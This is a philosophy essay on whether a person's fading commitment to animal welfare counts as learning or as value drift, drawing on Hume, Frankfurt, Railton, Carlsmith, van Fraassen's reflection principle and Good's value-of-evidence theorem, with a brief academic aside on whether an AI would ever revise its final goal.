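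These are good reasons for people to protect some of their goals, and Maya probably has both. But Marian doesn't seem to need either. She wants a blue wall and can get one by pressing a button, and that is enough even if she doesn't think that blue walls are morally important or that she will be worse off with a white one.

The timing argument is more plausible for goals that have little desire behind them. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and people intend to do many things they don't much want to do, such as clearing out the garage. If such an intention disappears overnight, it is hard to see what has been lost. One reader doubted that these are goals at all, arguing that if you tell your boss your goal is to finish a report you have no desire to finish, you are closer to lying. That seems too strong, because people often finish reports out of habit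 or duty. But Maya fears losing something she cares about, and on Frankfurt's account, caring about something includes wanting to go on wanting it.

### Rationality at a time and over time

In the timing argument, we look for a single moment at which the agent is irrational. Brian Hedden defends the view that rationality only concerns a person at a particular time, which philosophers call time-slice rationality. In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), he argues that no rational requirement directly links what you believe or want now to what you believed or wanted before. He also thinks that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

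On this view, Maya at 40 isn't irrational just for no longer wanting what she wanted at 24, any more than she is for disagreeing with her sister. This agrees with what Southan and colleagues say about Ronya on Tuesday, that once she no longer has the goal, no rule of reason obliges her to act on it.

But Marian's critic can also use Hedden's view to make a new argument. Suppose Marian has hired a painter to finish the wall on the second day, and the painter will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button has no downside for her, she would plainly be irrational not to press it. On Hedden's view, she should treat her own future motivation the same way as the painter's. The exception that Southan and colleagues make depends on Marian being the one who will lose the goal, which shouldn't matter if Hedden is right.

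Sergio Tenenbaum, by contrast, holds that being rational over a period takes more than being rational at each moment in it. *Rational Powers in Action III* gives the example of baking a cake, which takes time and leaves gaps in which the baker does things that aren't means to the cake. Any particular ten minutes away from the kitchen may be harmless, but a baker who spends the whole afternoon away will have no cake.

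Something like this could happen to Maya while she still cares about hens. Suppose that from 24 to 32 she intends to increase her donations but puts it off every month, because a month's delay makes very little difference. Any one of those delays would be hard to fault, but after eight years she has clearly failed to pursue her own end. We can use Tenenbaum's approach to criticise her for this, but it is less useful once she has stopped caring, because she no longer has that end.

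In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's theory is too narrow because it applies only to people already acting on their ends. Brunero thinks someone can be irrational about an intention before starting to carry it out. Marian's case supports this, since refusing to press the button seems just as foolish if she has decided to paint the wall but hasn't yet opened the tin.

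### Whether reasons can change a final goal

The argument so far concerns whether an agent may drop a goal, not whether it could have a good reason to revise a final one. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a sufficiently intelligent agent could have such a reason. The opposing view, which Totschnig calls the "finality argument", is that a rational agent will never revise its final goal, because no higher goal could justify the change.

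People seem to be counterexamples to the finality argument. Someone who has devoted years to a political cause may leave it and live for their family instead. Defenders of the argument reply that human minds are a muddle of instincts and social influences, and that such people never had a truly final goal. Häggström similarly suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion. He writes that the closest human approximation to a paperclip maximiser's dedication may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The comparison is awkward for anyone who wants Maya to admire the machine's steadfastness.

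Totschnig replies that an agent can't keep its goals separate from its understanding of the world. One reason is that the agent has to interpret the goal. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people who could use paperclips. It would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paperclip. A goal may even turn out to contain a mistaken idea. An example is a goal about phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed was released when things burned.

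Something similar could happen to Maya. At 24 she might think of suffering mainly as pain, and later decide that years of boredom in a bare cage count too. She would still be trying to reduce the suffering of hens, with a better idea of what that involves, even if she supported different campaigns and an old friend thought she had abandoned the cause. This kind of change is compatible with the finality argument, at least in principle.

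Totschnig's bolder claim is that an intelligent agent would also ask whether its goal was valid. It would understand that goals get their authority from the values they serve, and it wouldn't pursue a goal that served no value it recognised. Häggström's reply to Lindenfors applies again here: if a machine gives up paperclips for a higher value, paperclips were never its final goal.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which describes a machine that makes paperclips to serve humanity and moves on to something more useful once there are enough. Totschnig would probably say that this machine isn't fully autonomous, because its highest goal never changes. Dennis doubts that this matters much, since most people who watched the machine take up and drop projects would call it autonomous. Likewise, if Maya gives up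 on hens in C because she always cared most about doing good, her final goal may not have changed.

Totschnig can escape this reply if agents can discover values that they didn't start with. He thinks they could, whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will. Häggström, answering a similar argument by Müller and Cannon, considers a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. By its standard, a bad outcome is one in which it wins fewer games, so it might understand human ethics perfectly well and still not count killing everyone as bad. But Häggström allows that his conclusion might be different if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals.

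Dennis also objected, more practically, that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. No agent can predict all the effects of its actions, so even one that would never knowingly change its goal might change it by accident. An agent with limited time may also settle for an action that looks good enough. Maya's choices in D fit both descriptions.

### Changing without breaking a rule

Maya would violate Broome's requirement in D only if she were in Marian's position. She would have to believe, while she still cared about hens, that some step was necessary to achieve what she intended for them, and then not intend to take it. People rarely believe anything so definite about their own futures. Maya may think that seeing her activist friends every month would make her somewhat more likely to keep giving, without thinking it necessary.

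Whether to see those friends then depends on whether the benefits justify the time. Suppose she would give $100,000 to help hens after the age of 40 if she still cared about them, and that the monthly dinners would raise the chance that she still cares from 50% to 60%. The dinners would add $10,000 to her expected donations and take up about 190 evenings over sixteen years. She might reasonably decide either way, depending on how much she enjoys the company.

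In C, Maya gives up her goal outright because an argument has convinced her, which doesn't violate means-rationality. The head injury in E isn't a decision, so it can't be an irrational one, but people still try to prevent head injuries by wearing helmets.

It can make sense to fear drift even if drift isn't irrational. Suppose the hens relied on a colleague of Maya's who ran the campaign, and Maya heard that this colleague was thinking of leaving to become a potter. Leaving wouldn't be irrational, but Maya would still have reason to worry, and she might offer the colleague a pay rise. Maya's own later self could also leave without being irrational, and the hens would still lose her help.

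Given the timing argument, the younger Maya couldn't accuse her 40-year-old self of being irrational merely for having dropped the goal. She would have to give her older self a reason to care about hens.

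## Whether values can be learned

The younger Maya can correct her older self only if they can be right or wrong about what matters. She can clearly learn facts about charities, as in A, or about nervous systems, as in B, but it is much less clear that anyone can learn what is worth valuing for its own sake. If nobody can, the argument in C and the mortgage in D are more alike than they seem, because each just changes her final values.

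### Facts about what matters

Moral realists think there are facts about what matters that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, how much a hen's suffering counts is a little like how far away the moon is, in that people can be wrong about it and can become less wrong. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes a more ambitious form of realism, in which these facts go beyond anything in a scientific picture of the world.

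For a realist, C is learning if the argument is sound and brings Maya's view closer to the facts. Suppose the true weight of a hen's suffering in the earlier scoring example is 2. When the argument moves Maya from 10 to 1.25, she becomes more accurate. In D her weight might also fall to 1.25, making her just as accurate at age 40, but only by luck, because her mortgage has no connection with how much hens matter. Similarly, someone who forgets a false belief hasn't discovered that it was false.

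Realism therefore makes it easy to see why Maya would fear D, since she thinks her view about hens is right and expects to stop holding it. If she mainly wants to be right, she has less to fear from C. But realism implies only that a later view can be more accurate, not that it will be.

Realists also need Maya to be talking about the same thing at both ages. Sharon Street argued that different communities could use "good" for different properties, and that no standard independent of their attitudes would settle whose use was better. Timothy Williamson replied that both communities might still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends his reply. But this reply makes it harder to count C as learning. If the activists Maya knew at 24 and the philosophers she reads later use "matters" for different properties, she could be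 right both times without having corrected anything.

### Reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume held that a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or it may lead us to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, the mistake is in the belief, and the passion gives way once we see the mistake. In Hume's example, you want a piece of fruit because you think it is delicious, and you stop wanting it when someone convinces you that it isn't.

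These two kinds of mistake fit B and A almost exactly. In B, Maya was trying to prevent suffering that didn't exist, and in A she chose charities that didn't work. C, as described, involves neither mistake. Hume thought it wouldn't be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, so on his view it can't be contrary to reason to give hens a weight of 10, or of 1.25. He could say that an argument caused the change in C and a mortgage caused the change in D, but he couldn't say that reason had improved her final values only in C.

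Hume can explain why C still feels like learning. He thought that some desires, such as kindness to children or a general wish for good, are so calm that we notice them mostly through their effects and mistake them for reason. Maya may always have had a calm wish to help whoever is worst off. If the argument showed her that some people are worse off than any hen, she learned something about how to satisfy that wish, and her deepest value stayed the same.

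On Hume's view, Maya isn't confused if she fears either change. She can't reassure herself that her later self will know better what to want, because there are no facts about what she should want. For the same reason, she can't accuse her later self of a mistake. She simply wants the hens to be better off and can see that she may stop helping them.

### Can a desire be a belief?

One way to resist Hume is to say that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. Values would then be as easy to learn as any other beliefs. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends Hume against an opponent of this sort. The opponent describes a department choosing between two job candidates, Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your desires, because you believe it would be good to appoint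 the better philosopher. Lewis replies that you do have a desire to hire the best candidate. That desire is cold, while your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, but cold desires can move us too.

Lewis then used decision theory to argue that a rational person's desires can't always match their beliefs about what is good. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out the simpler proof that Lewis gave in 1996. Suppose we measure how much Maya wants a ban on cages from 0 to 1, and that this number always equals her confidence that a ban would be good. In symbols, V(*A*) = C(*A*°), where *A* is "the ban has passed" and *A*° is "the ban is good". With invented numbers, the proof goes like this:

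- Maya thinks it 50% likely that the ban has passed and 50% likely that it is good, and takes the two questions to be unrelated. There are four possible combinations, each with a probability of 25%, and her desire for the ban is 0.5.
- If she learned that the ban had passed, she would still be 50% confident that it was good, so her desire would stay at 0.5. Lewis thought this was as it should be, because finding out that something has happened shouldn't change how much we value it.
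- Instead, a reliable friend tells her that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out the combination in which the ban hasn't passed and isn't good. The other three now have a probability of one third each.
- The ban is good in two of those three, so her confidence that it is good rises to 2/3, and her desire must rise with it.
- If she now learns that the ban has passed, two combinations remain, and the ban is good in one of them. Her desire must fall back to 1/2, just because she found out that the ban had passed.

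Lewis concluded that we must give up either the standard way of revising probabilities or the idea that desires match beliefs about the good, and he gave up the second.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reply that it is reasonable for a desire to change when we learn that it has come true. In the decision theory that Lewis used, how desirable something is depends on how much we would welcome the news of it. Maya might pay $1,000 to bring about a ban, but she would pay nothing if she knew it had already passed.

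But Bradley and Stefánsson don't think this saves the simple equation, which leaves out how good things are. They imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and just as certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but you can't be twice as certain that it would be good, because that would be nearly 200%.

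Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is the average of their possible degrees of goodness, weighted by probability. If Maya is 50% confident that the right weight for a hen's suffering is 10 and 50% confident that it is 2, she should give it a weight of 6. If an argument then leaves her only 10% confident in the higher figure, she should give it 2.8. Bradley and Stefánsson find that a rule like Broome's is consistent with decision theory, provided that the content of claims about value can vary with a person's beliefs.

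Lewis's proof therefore doesn't prevent us from counting C as learning. Campbell also points out that Lewis never tried to refute the view that all rational people want the same objective good, so a realist who holds that view can ignore the proof. Accepting Broome's rule wouldn't refute Hume either, since a rule about how desires and beliefs should match doesn't imply that beliefs can create desires. The rule also leaves open what would make one of Maya's weights the right one. Hájek and Pettit (2004) observe in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the proof fails if what counts as good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging, as many philosophers believe.

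### What we already care about

Some philosophers, including Frankfurt, look for the standard within the person. Frankfurt argues that something is important only if it makes a difference, and that the difference must itself be important. To judge whether the difference is important, we must already know what matters, which leads to an endless regress. He thinks we can stop the regress only by starting from what we actually care about. Maya would then start by asking what she cares about, which is a factual question about herself.

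She can still get the answer wrong. She might find that two things she loves conflict and have to work out which she loves more. She might misunderstand hens, or what loving them will require of her. She might also misunderstand herself because, in Frankfurt's view, the will is as real as anything outside us and often harder to make out. But he thinks that once she has cleared up these mistakes, "there is nothing else to get right".

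On this account, C can be learning if the argument helps Maya see that she has always cared more about people. If she really did care more about hens, the argument has replaced one love with another without correcting anything. In D, she neither makes nor corrects a mistake. Hens mattered to her at 24 and no longer do at 40. Her fear at 24 makes sense because nothing has more authority over her than what she wholeheartedly loves.

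Frankfurt does set limits on what a person can rationally care about. Unlike Hume, he thinks a man who would destroy the world to save his finger is irrational, because the man's will is defective even though his logic may be faultless. Frankfurt could say much the same about Maya if propaganda left her wanting animals to suffer for its own sake. But an interest in kitchens is well within those limits.

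In a footnote, he leaves open whether we should also count what a person would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. Other philosophers have based whole theories on that idea.

### What Maya would want if she knew more

When someone's desires change after they learn more, the change often looks like progress, and the new information seems to have caused it. Loeb (1995) notes that thoughts like this have led many philosophers to define a person's good by what that person would want if fully informed.

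Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. If he knew everything relevant, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account that is why clear fluids are good for him. Railton used this test to define what is good for a person, and then built an account of moral rightness from that definition, but we can also apply the test to Maya's concern for hens.

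Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that might affect their desires, without relying on value judgements. On Brandt's view, whatever they would still desire afterwards is rational to desire. Michael Smith asks what we would want if we were fully rational, which includes having worked our desires into a coherent whole. He expects that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things in the same circumstances.

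These differences affect what Maya can get wrong. Murphy (1999) observes that Railton requires full information, while Brandt requires only established facts. If scientists first publish the evidence about hens' nervous systems when Maya is 35, her concern at 24 could fail Railton's test but pass Brandt's.

On any of these theories, C is learning if a fully informed Maya would have accepted the argument's conclusion. D is drift even if it happened to leave her with the values she would have reached by reflection, because she didn't reach them by learning anything. It makes sense for her to fear moving away from her idealised values, but much less sense to fear moving towards them.

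But the standard also depends on whose values are idealised. Most of these theories start from the person's actual psychology and correct it. If Maya's concern for hens has gone by 40, correcting her psychology at that age may not bring it back. D would then have changed the standard as well as her values, and by the new standard she would have nothing to regret. She avoids this problem only if Smith is right that everyone's idealised values would converge.

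### Several idealised Mayas

Joe Carlsmith, who had been attracted to this kind of theory, objects in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) that there may be many reasonable ways to idealise the same person, and that these lead to different values. If Maya were a machine with her goal written in one part of her program, we could give her more information and check that the goal was still there. But Maya, like other people, has a jumble of desires, habits and intuitions, and the theory is supposed to work out what values they amount to. We can't choose a way of idealising her by checking that it preserves her values, because the way we choose determines what her values are.

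Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on them. The question is whether they must read it to be fully informed. The altruist would call the book brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes.

The order in which people learn things might also matter. Suppose two idealised versions of Maya read the same two books. The first starts with a slaughterhouse worker's memoir, and then sees a treatise on the special importance of people as a clever excuse. The second starts with the treatise and finds the memoir sentimental. They have the same information, but the first gives hens a weight of 10 and the second gives them a weight of 1.

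Maya could choose the method she now trusts most, but she may be torn between several, or trust the wrong one. She could ask which method her idealised self would choose, but she would first have to know which idealised self to ask. It also isn't enough that a method passes its own test, since a cult could brainwash her into thinking the cult's methods were ideal. Zhuang (2025) finds a similar difficulty in Railton's account, which either is circular or fails to explain why a person should be moved by what they would want if fully informed.

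Defenders can reply that the methods may converge if we carry them far enough. For example, the order in which Maya read the two books might stop mattering after she has read ten thousand. Nobody knows whether this is true, and Hume's followers have reason to doubt it, because if some facts can't establish what we should want, it is unclear why all the facts together could.

A better reply is that the standard can be useful even if it is vague, just as some people are clearly bald although nobody can say where baldness begins. Carlsmith thinks none of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats. Suppose nine of ten reasonable methods leave Maya preferring fewer caged hens to a better kitchen, but the ten split evenly over whether hens matter nearly as much as people. By this standard, D is almost certainly a change for the worse, but nobody can say whether C is a change for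 the better. Maya could then have good reason to fear drift even if she cannot tell which arguments she ought to welcome.

Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers whom he can choose to follow or ignore. He thinks that people partly create their values by making such choices, and that even a self produced by ideal reflection has no authority over someone who rejects it. One reader added that people who are unsure what they value have little to lose by hoping for convergence and following wherever reflection leads, but those with firm convictions may give up something they think worth fighting for and get a fairly arbitrary result in return.

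### Learning from experience

People often seem to learn what matters by trying things, not only by reading books and hearing arguments. Millgram, who treats boredom as information about an end, defended a more general view in *Practical Induction* (1997). In practical induction, we find many particular things of some kind worthwhile and conclude that things of that kind are worth pursuing, just as in ordinary induction we see many black ravens and conclude that ravens are black. Pleasure and displeasure have the role that observation has in science.

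A follower of Hume could say that this is only learning about means. If Maya tries gardening and loves it, she has discovered another way to get pleasure, which she already wanted. Millgram answers that pleasure is usually a sign that something is going well, rather than the goal itself. A walker who enjoys reaching a summit usually wanted to climb the mountain, and wouldn't settle for a pill that gave them the same feeling in the car park.

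If emotions can be evidence in a similar way, the pity Maya felt when she first saw a farm was evidence of how the hens' lives were going and why it mattered. An emotion can mislead, as our eyes can, but that is a reason to check it against other experiences rather than ignore it. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim, for example, was a better guide than his moral belief that he should turn Jim in.

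On this view, D is more complicated than it looks. Between 24 and 40, Maya may well learn that friendship and a comfortable home are worth more than she realised, and it would be reasonable for her to spend more on them. But she hasn't learned anything about hens, because she has stopped having experiences that involve them. Her fading pity isn't evidence that hens matter less, either, just as people who live near a tannery stop noticing the smell even though the air is no cleaner.

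C fits this view less neatly because a philosophical argument isn't an experience. A believer in practical induction would want to know whether its premises rest on experience. If the argument reminds Maya how much worse her own grief was than anything she has seen in a barn, it draws on evidence she already had. If it depends entirely on an abstract principle, she might treat it as a hypothesis and see whether it still seems right after she has spent time with the people she would help if she accepted it.

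The main difficulty is that experiences can change the person who is judging them. Carlsmith considers machines that produce bliss so intense that users come to regard time in the machine as the highest good. They have had an experience the rest of us lack, and they are sincere about what it taught them. We could say that they discovered how good bliss is, or that they became addicted, and we can't tell which from the strength of their feelings. So Maya can want to learn from experience and still reasonably refuse some experiences.

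### When a concept splits in two

It is sometimes hard to say whether a person's values have changed at all. In a set of notes on changes of values, Brewer distinguishes "conceptual clarification" from both correcting a factual belief and changing one's values at a deep level. In conceptual clarification, you care about something, find out that you were confused about what it includes, and what you value changes as a result.

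Suppose Maya, at 24, thinks of suffering as a bad feeling that an animal struggles to escape. In every case she knows of, the feeling and the struggle occur together, so she has never asked which of them she cares about. Now suppose scientists discover that hens kept in cages for a long time feel wretched but no longer try to get away, and that farmed prawns fight hard to escape harm but feel nothing. With $5,000, Maya can help 1,000 of these hens or 4,000 of the prawns.

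If suffering is the feeling, she should help the hens. If it is the struggle, she should help the prawns. If either one is enough, she should probably still help the prawns, because there are four times as many of them. If suffering requires both, neither group is suffering and she should spend the money elsewhere. All of these answers fit everything Maya said and did before the discovery.

Perhaps she cared about the feeling all along. She never pitied a mimosa plant for folding its leaves when touched, and she might say at once that she never worried about a struggle that nobody felt. In that case, she still holds her old value and understands it better. But she might have had no settled view. If she would have chosen the feeling after seeing a motionless hen, and the struggle after seeing a prawn thrash in a net, nothing about her at 24 determines the right answer. She has to make her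 value more definite than it was, which is partly a decision.

Two people in an online discussion considered the example of someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning. When this person considers replacing the gear with a copy, they realise they would be happy as long as some gear drove the piston. One participant thought the person had learned what they had valued from the beginning. The other thought they might have switched from valuing the object to valuing its function, without correcting any mistake, because the new value was simpler and easier to apply. The first replied that a wish for simplicity can't explain much by itself, since the simplest values would be no values at all.

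Maya can't avoid this kind of change by holding on to her old value, because that value doesn't determine where she should send the $5,000. She can reasonably fear choosing carelessly, or choosing whichever meaning is most convenient for her. But if she helps the hens and an old friend helps the prawns, each may think the other has drifted, although both have kept as much of their old concern as they could.

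B and C can be hard to tell apart in the same way. If the evidence in B showed that the animals struggle but feel nothing, Maya might have learned a fact about them or changed her values. Which one it is depends on what she meant by "suffering", and she may never have decided.

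## What follows from predicting your own change of mind

Maya can be unsure whether a claim about hens is true, whatever would make it true or false. Suppose that at 24 she is 60% confident that a hen's suffering counts fully, meaning as much as similar suffering in a person. She has one gift to make. A gift to the hen charity is worth 100 if hens count fully and nothing if they don't. A gift to a charity for people is worth 50 either way. She plans to give to the hen charity because its expected value is 60, which is more than 50.

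She could first spend a few months studying the kind of philosophy that changes her mind in C. She thinks there is a 75% chance that this would lower her confidence to 48%, in which case she would give to people instead of hens, and a 25% chance that it would raise it to 96%. If she only wanted to help hens, this prediction would be a reason not to study. The reasoning changes if we treat her as uncertain about how much hens matter.

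### What a learner should expect

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that our present confidence should match the confidence we expect to have later. He called this rule the reflection principle. In symbols,

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*,

where Cr₀ is a person's confidence now, Cr₁ is their confidence later, and the upright bar means "given that". If Maya somehow found out today that she would be 48% confident in the spring, she should be 48% confident today. If she doesn't know where she will end up, her present confidence should be the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her forecast passes this test, because 0.75 × 48% + 0.25 × 96% = 60%.

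We can see why the average has to stay the same by imagining 100 equally likely cases. Hens count fully in 60 of them. Studying sorts the cases into two groups. The larger has 75 cases, and hens count fully in 36 of them (48%). The smaller has 25, and hens count fully in 24 of them (96%). Maya learns which group she is in by studying, but studying can't change the number of cases in which hens count fully.

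This also explains how a fall in confidence can be likely even though the average doesn't change. If Maya looks for a fatal flaw in the argument against hens, she would find one in 24 of the 60 cases where hens count fully, and in only 1 of the 40 where they don't. Finding the flaw would be strong evidence for hens. Failing to find it would be weaker evidence against them, but is more likely. A person who expects only to learn can therefore predict that they will probably become less confident, but not that they will become less confident on average.

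### Why it pays to look first

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before making a choice never lowers the choice's expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had come close to it in a 1931 paper.

If study lowers Maya's confidence to 48%, she will value a gift to hens at 48 and a gift to people at 50, so she will give to people. If it raises her confidence to 96%, she will value a gift to hens at 96, so she will give to hens. The expected value of studying first is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 96 = 61.5, compared with 60 if she gives straight away.

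The general proof works in the same way. Let *U*(*a*) be the expected value of an action *a*, and *U*(*a* | *e*) its expected value after learning *e*. Good showed that

Σ *P*(*e*) × max *U*(*a* | *e*) ≥ max *U*(*a*),

where *P*(*e*) is the probability of learning *e*, Σ adds up the possible results, and "max" picks the best available action. Someone who looks at the evidence could always ignore it and do what they were going to do anyway. That policy has the same expected value as not looking. Choosing the best action after each result does at least as well, and it does better if any result would change the choice for good reason. If the likely outcome of Maya's study were a fall to 52% and the unlikely one a rise to 84%, she would give to hens in both cases and would gain nothing by studying.

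The theorem doesn't guarantee that study will turn out well. In 36 of the 100 cases, Maya gives to people although hens count fully, so she gets 50 instead of 100. In 39 cases, she gives to people and hens don't count fully, so she gets 50 instead of nothing. In the other 25, she gives to hens, as she would have without studying. She is therefore right to think that study could easily lead her astray, but it is still worth doing because it is slightly more likely to prevent a mistake than to cause one.

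Good's proof rests on several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing, and having it doesn't change which actions are available.
- Whatever Maya learns is true.
- Her choice of action makes no difference to whether hens count fully.
- She maximises expected value.
- She is certain that she will conditionalise, which means that her confidence in *A* after learning *E* will equal her earlier confidence in *A* given *E*.
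- What she values stays the same while she learns.

The first assumption matters for Maya because a few months of study are rarely free. If she had $5,000 to give and paid for her books and courses out of it, studying for this gift alone would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about $120. But the same study could guide every later gift too, so if she planned to make ten such gifts, she could sensibly spend ten times as much.

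### When the concern fades by itself

Now suppose that Maya doesn't study and learns nothing more about hens. There is a 50% chance that her concern for them will fade before she makes the gift, as it does in D, and that she will give to people as a result. As she judges it now, the expected value of her gift falls to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55.

By Maya's own reckoning, study adds 1.5 to the value of her gift and fading takes away 5, although study was more likely to make her switch (a 75% chance against 50%). Someone who counted only how often donors stop giving to hens would therefore mistake study for the greater danger. For the same reason, we can't infer from Savoie's finding that about half of his acquaintances had cut back how much was lost, even if we could be sure that all of those who cut back had changed their values.

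Study does better because it makes her more likely to switch when hens don't count fully. She switches in 39 of the 40 cases where they don't and in 36 of the 60 where they do, so her change of mind is loosely connected with whether hens count fully. Fading, like a coin toss, takes her away from hens in half the cases of each kind, 30 of the 60 where they count fully and 20 of the 40 where they don't.

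This suggests a test Maya can apply at 24, which is to ask whether she expects to care less about hens on average, after allowing for the chance that she will care more. If she does, she is not expecting to learn, unless she should already have changed her mind. D fails this test because she foresees only caring less. She can't name anything she might discover through a mortgage and sixteen years of dinner parties that would leave her more convinced about hens than she is now.

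The test detects only some kinds of drift. Suppose Maya's confidence will depend on her mood. A good winter will raise it to 100% and a bad one will lower it to 20%, and the two are equally likely. The average is 60%, so she passes. But her mood has nothing to do with whether hens matter, and by her current view her gift is again worth only 55, because half the time she will give to people for no reason. So a predictable fall in confidence shows that something other than learning is going on, but a steady average doesn't rule it out.

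### If she should already have changed her mind

The exception matters because without it the test would protect every opinion a person happens to hold. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses an example from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. This gives her a reason to doubt her hypothesis now, even though she doesn't yet have the contrary evidence she expects.

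Briggs disagrees. If the scientist is sure that what she learns will be true, that it won't mislead her and that she will respond to it properly, she should lower her confidence now. The record of other small-town scientists is evidence about her hypothesis, and she already has it.

Maya could be in the scientist's position. Suppose ten of her friends cared about hens as much as she does, read the philosophy she is thinking of reading, and ended up about 30% confident that hens count fully. If she thinks they reasoned well and expects to follow them, she can't stay at 60% and call the coming drop learning. She should already be at about 30% and giving to people. If she thinks their new mortgages made the argument attractive to them, she can keep her 60%, but she has to see the drop she expects in her own confidence as something to guard against.

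People who talk about their future opinions often want to avoid this choice. Someone may say that they will probably grow out of their idealism, as everyone does, and keep acting on it in the meantime. That is consistent if they think growing out of it would be a loss, or if they only ever meant their idealism for their twenties. But if they think their older self will know better about what matters, they have no good reason to wait to change their mind.

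### Later selves who can't be trusted

Van Fraassen meant reflection to be a requirement on everyone, and he defended it by showing that anyone who violates it will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose Maya is 60% confident today that hens count fully, and certain that she will be 40% confident next year. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays $100 if hens count fully, and she buys it for $60, which she thinks is a fair price. Next year he buys it back for $40, which by then also seems fair to her, and she has lost $20. She loses the money even if no one ever settles the bet, and it is hard to imagine how anyone would settle a bet about morality.

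But the principle has absurd consequences for someone who expects their judgement to fail. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you learn that you are about to take it, reflection requires you to be 99% confident already that you will be able to fly. Maher (1992) gives a more ordinary example in *Diachronic Rationality*. It seems right to discount any opinions you will form when you are drunk. In a reply to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) said that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the song of the sirens would disturb his mind.

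Forgetting causes the same problem. For example, you are eating spaghetti and know that in a year you will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You will then be 10% confident that you ate it tonight, but that is no reason to doubt that you are eating it now. If Maya's concern rests partly on what she saw at the farm, she may lose it by forgetting what she saw, without encountering any reason against it.

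Briggs therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will conditionalise on true evidence. Nobody can be quite certain of that, so Briggs adds a corrected version for everyone else:

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*ᵣ.

The correction, *D*ᵣ, is the amount by which a person expects their later confidence of *r* to exceed what their evidence will support. It is negative if they expect to be less confident than they should be. In one of Briggs's examples, you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin has landed, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says it landed heads, you should be only 95% confident, since there is a 10% chance that he is guessing and half of his guesses are wrong. The correction is therefore five percentage points.

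Maya can use the same correction. Suppose she might attend a seminar with a brilliant lecturer who thinks animals matter little. She judges that if she came out of it 40% confident, the lecturer's charm would have pushed her ten points below what the arguments support. So if she learned today that she would end up at 40%, she should move to 50%, where she would be indifferent between the two charities.

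Maya may find it difficult to decide how large the correction should be. Briggs imagines a student wondering whether to enrol at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. The student is unsure about God's existence but expects to be 90% confident of it after some years there. The student could think the university would ruin their standards of evidence, make them sensitive to evidence they now overlook, or do some of both. Reflection applies only on the second view. C leaves Maya with the same problem, because a philosophical training would change her standards for judging arguments as well as giving her new arguments to judge.

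Philosophers also dispute what the bookmaker's profit shows. Christensen thought that a person whose beliefs differ at two times is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree, which is close to Hedden's view that rationality concerns one moment at a time. Briggs replies that planning would be impossible if our earlier and later selves agreed no better than strangers do. But Briggs thinks that violating reflection shows only self-doubt, a suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be out of order, which can be well founded. Maya loses $20 because her concern will fade, but she hasn't made a mistake today. Lowering her confidence to 40% now would protect her from the bookmaker, but she would give up today the confidence she expects to lose later.

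### When free evidence can do harm

Good's theorem needs a similar qualification, because it assumes that a person is certain they will respond to evidence correctly. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that hardly anyone should be certain of this, and that a sensible person who isn't may have to turn down free evidence.

In Neth's example, a gambler called Ann will bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. She can watch the first toss before she chooses her bet. If she responds to it properly, she will make a small bet with an expected gain of a third of a dollar. But she may read too much into one toss and make a reckless bet with an expected loss of $2. If the chance of this is more than one in seven, she does better not to watch. Her reasonable doubt today about how she will respond makes watching a bad idea, even if she would in fact respond properly.

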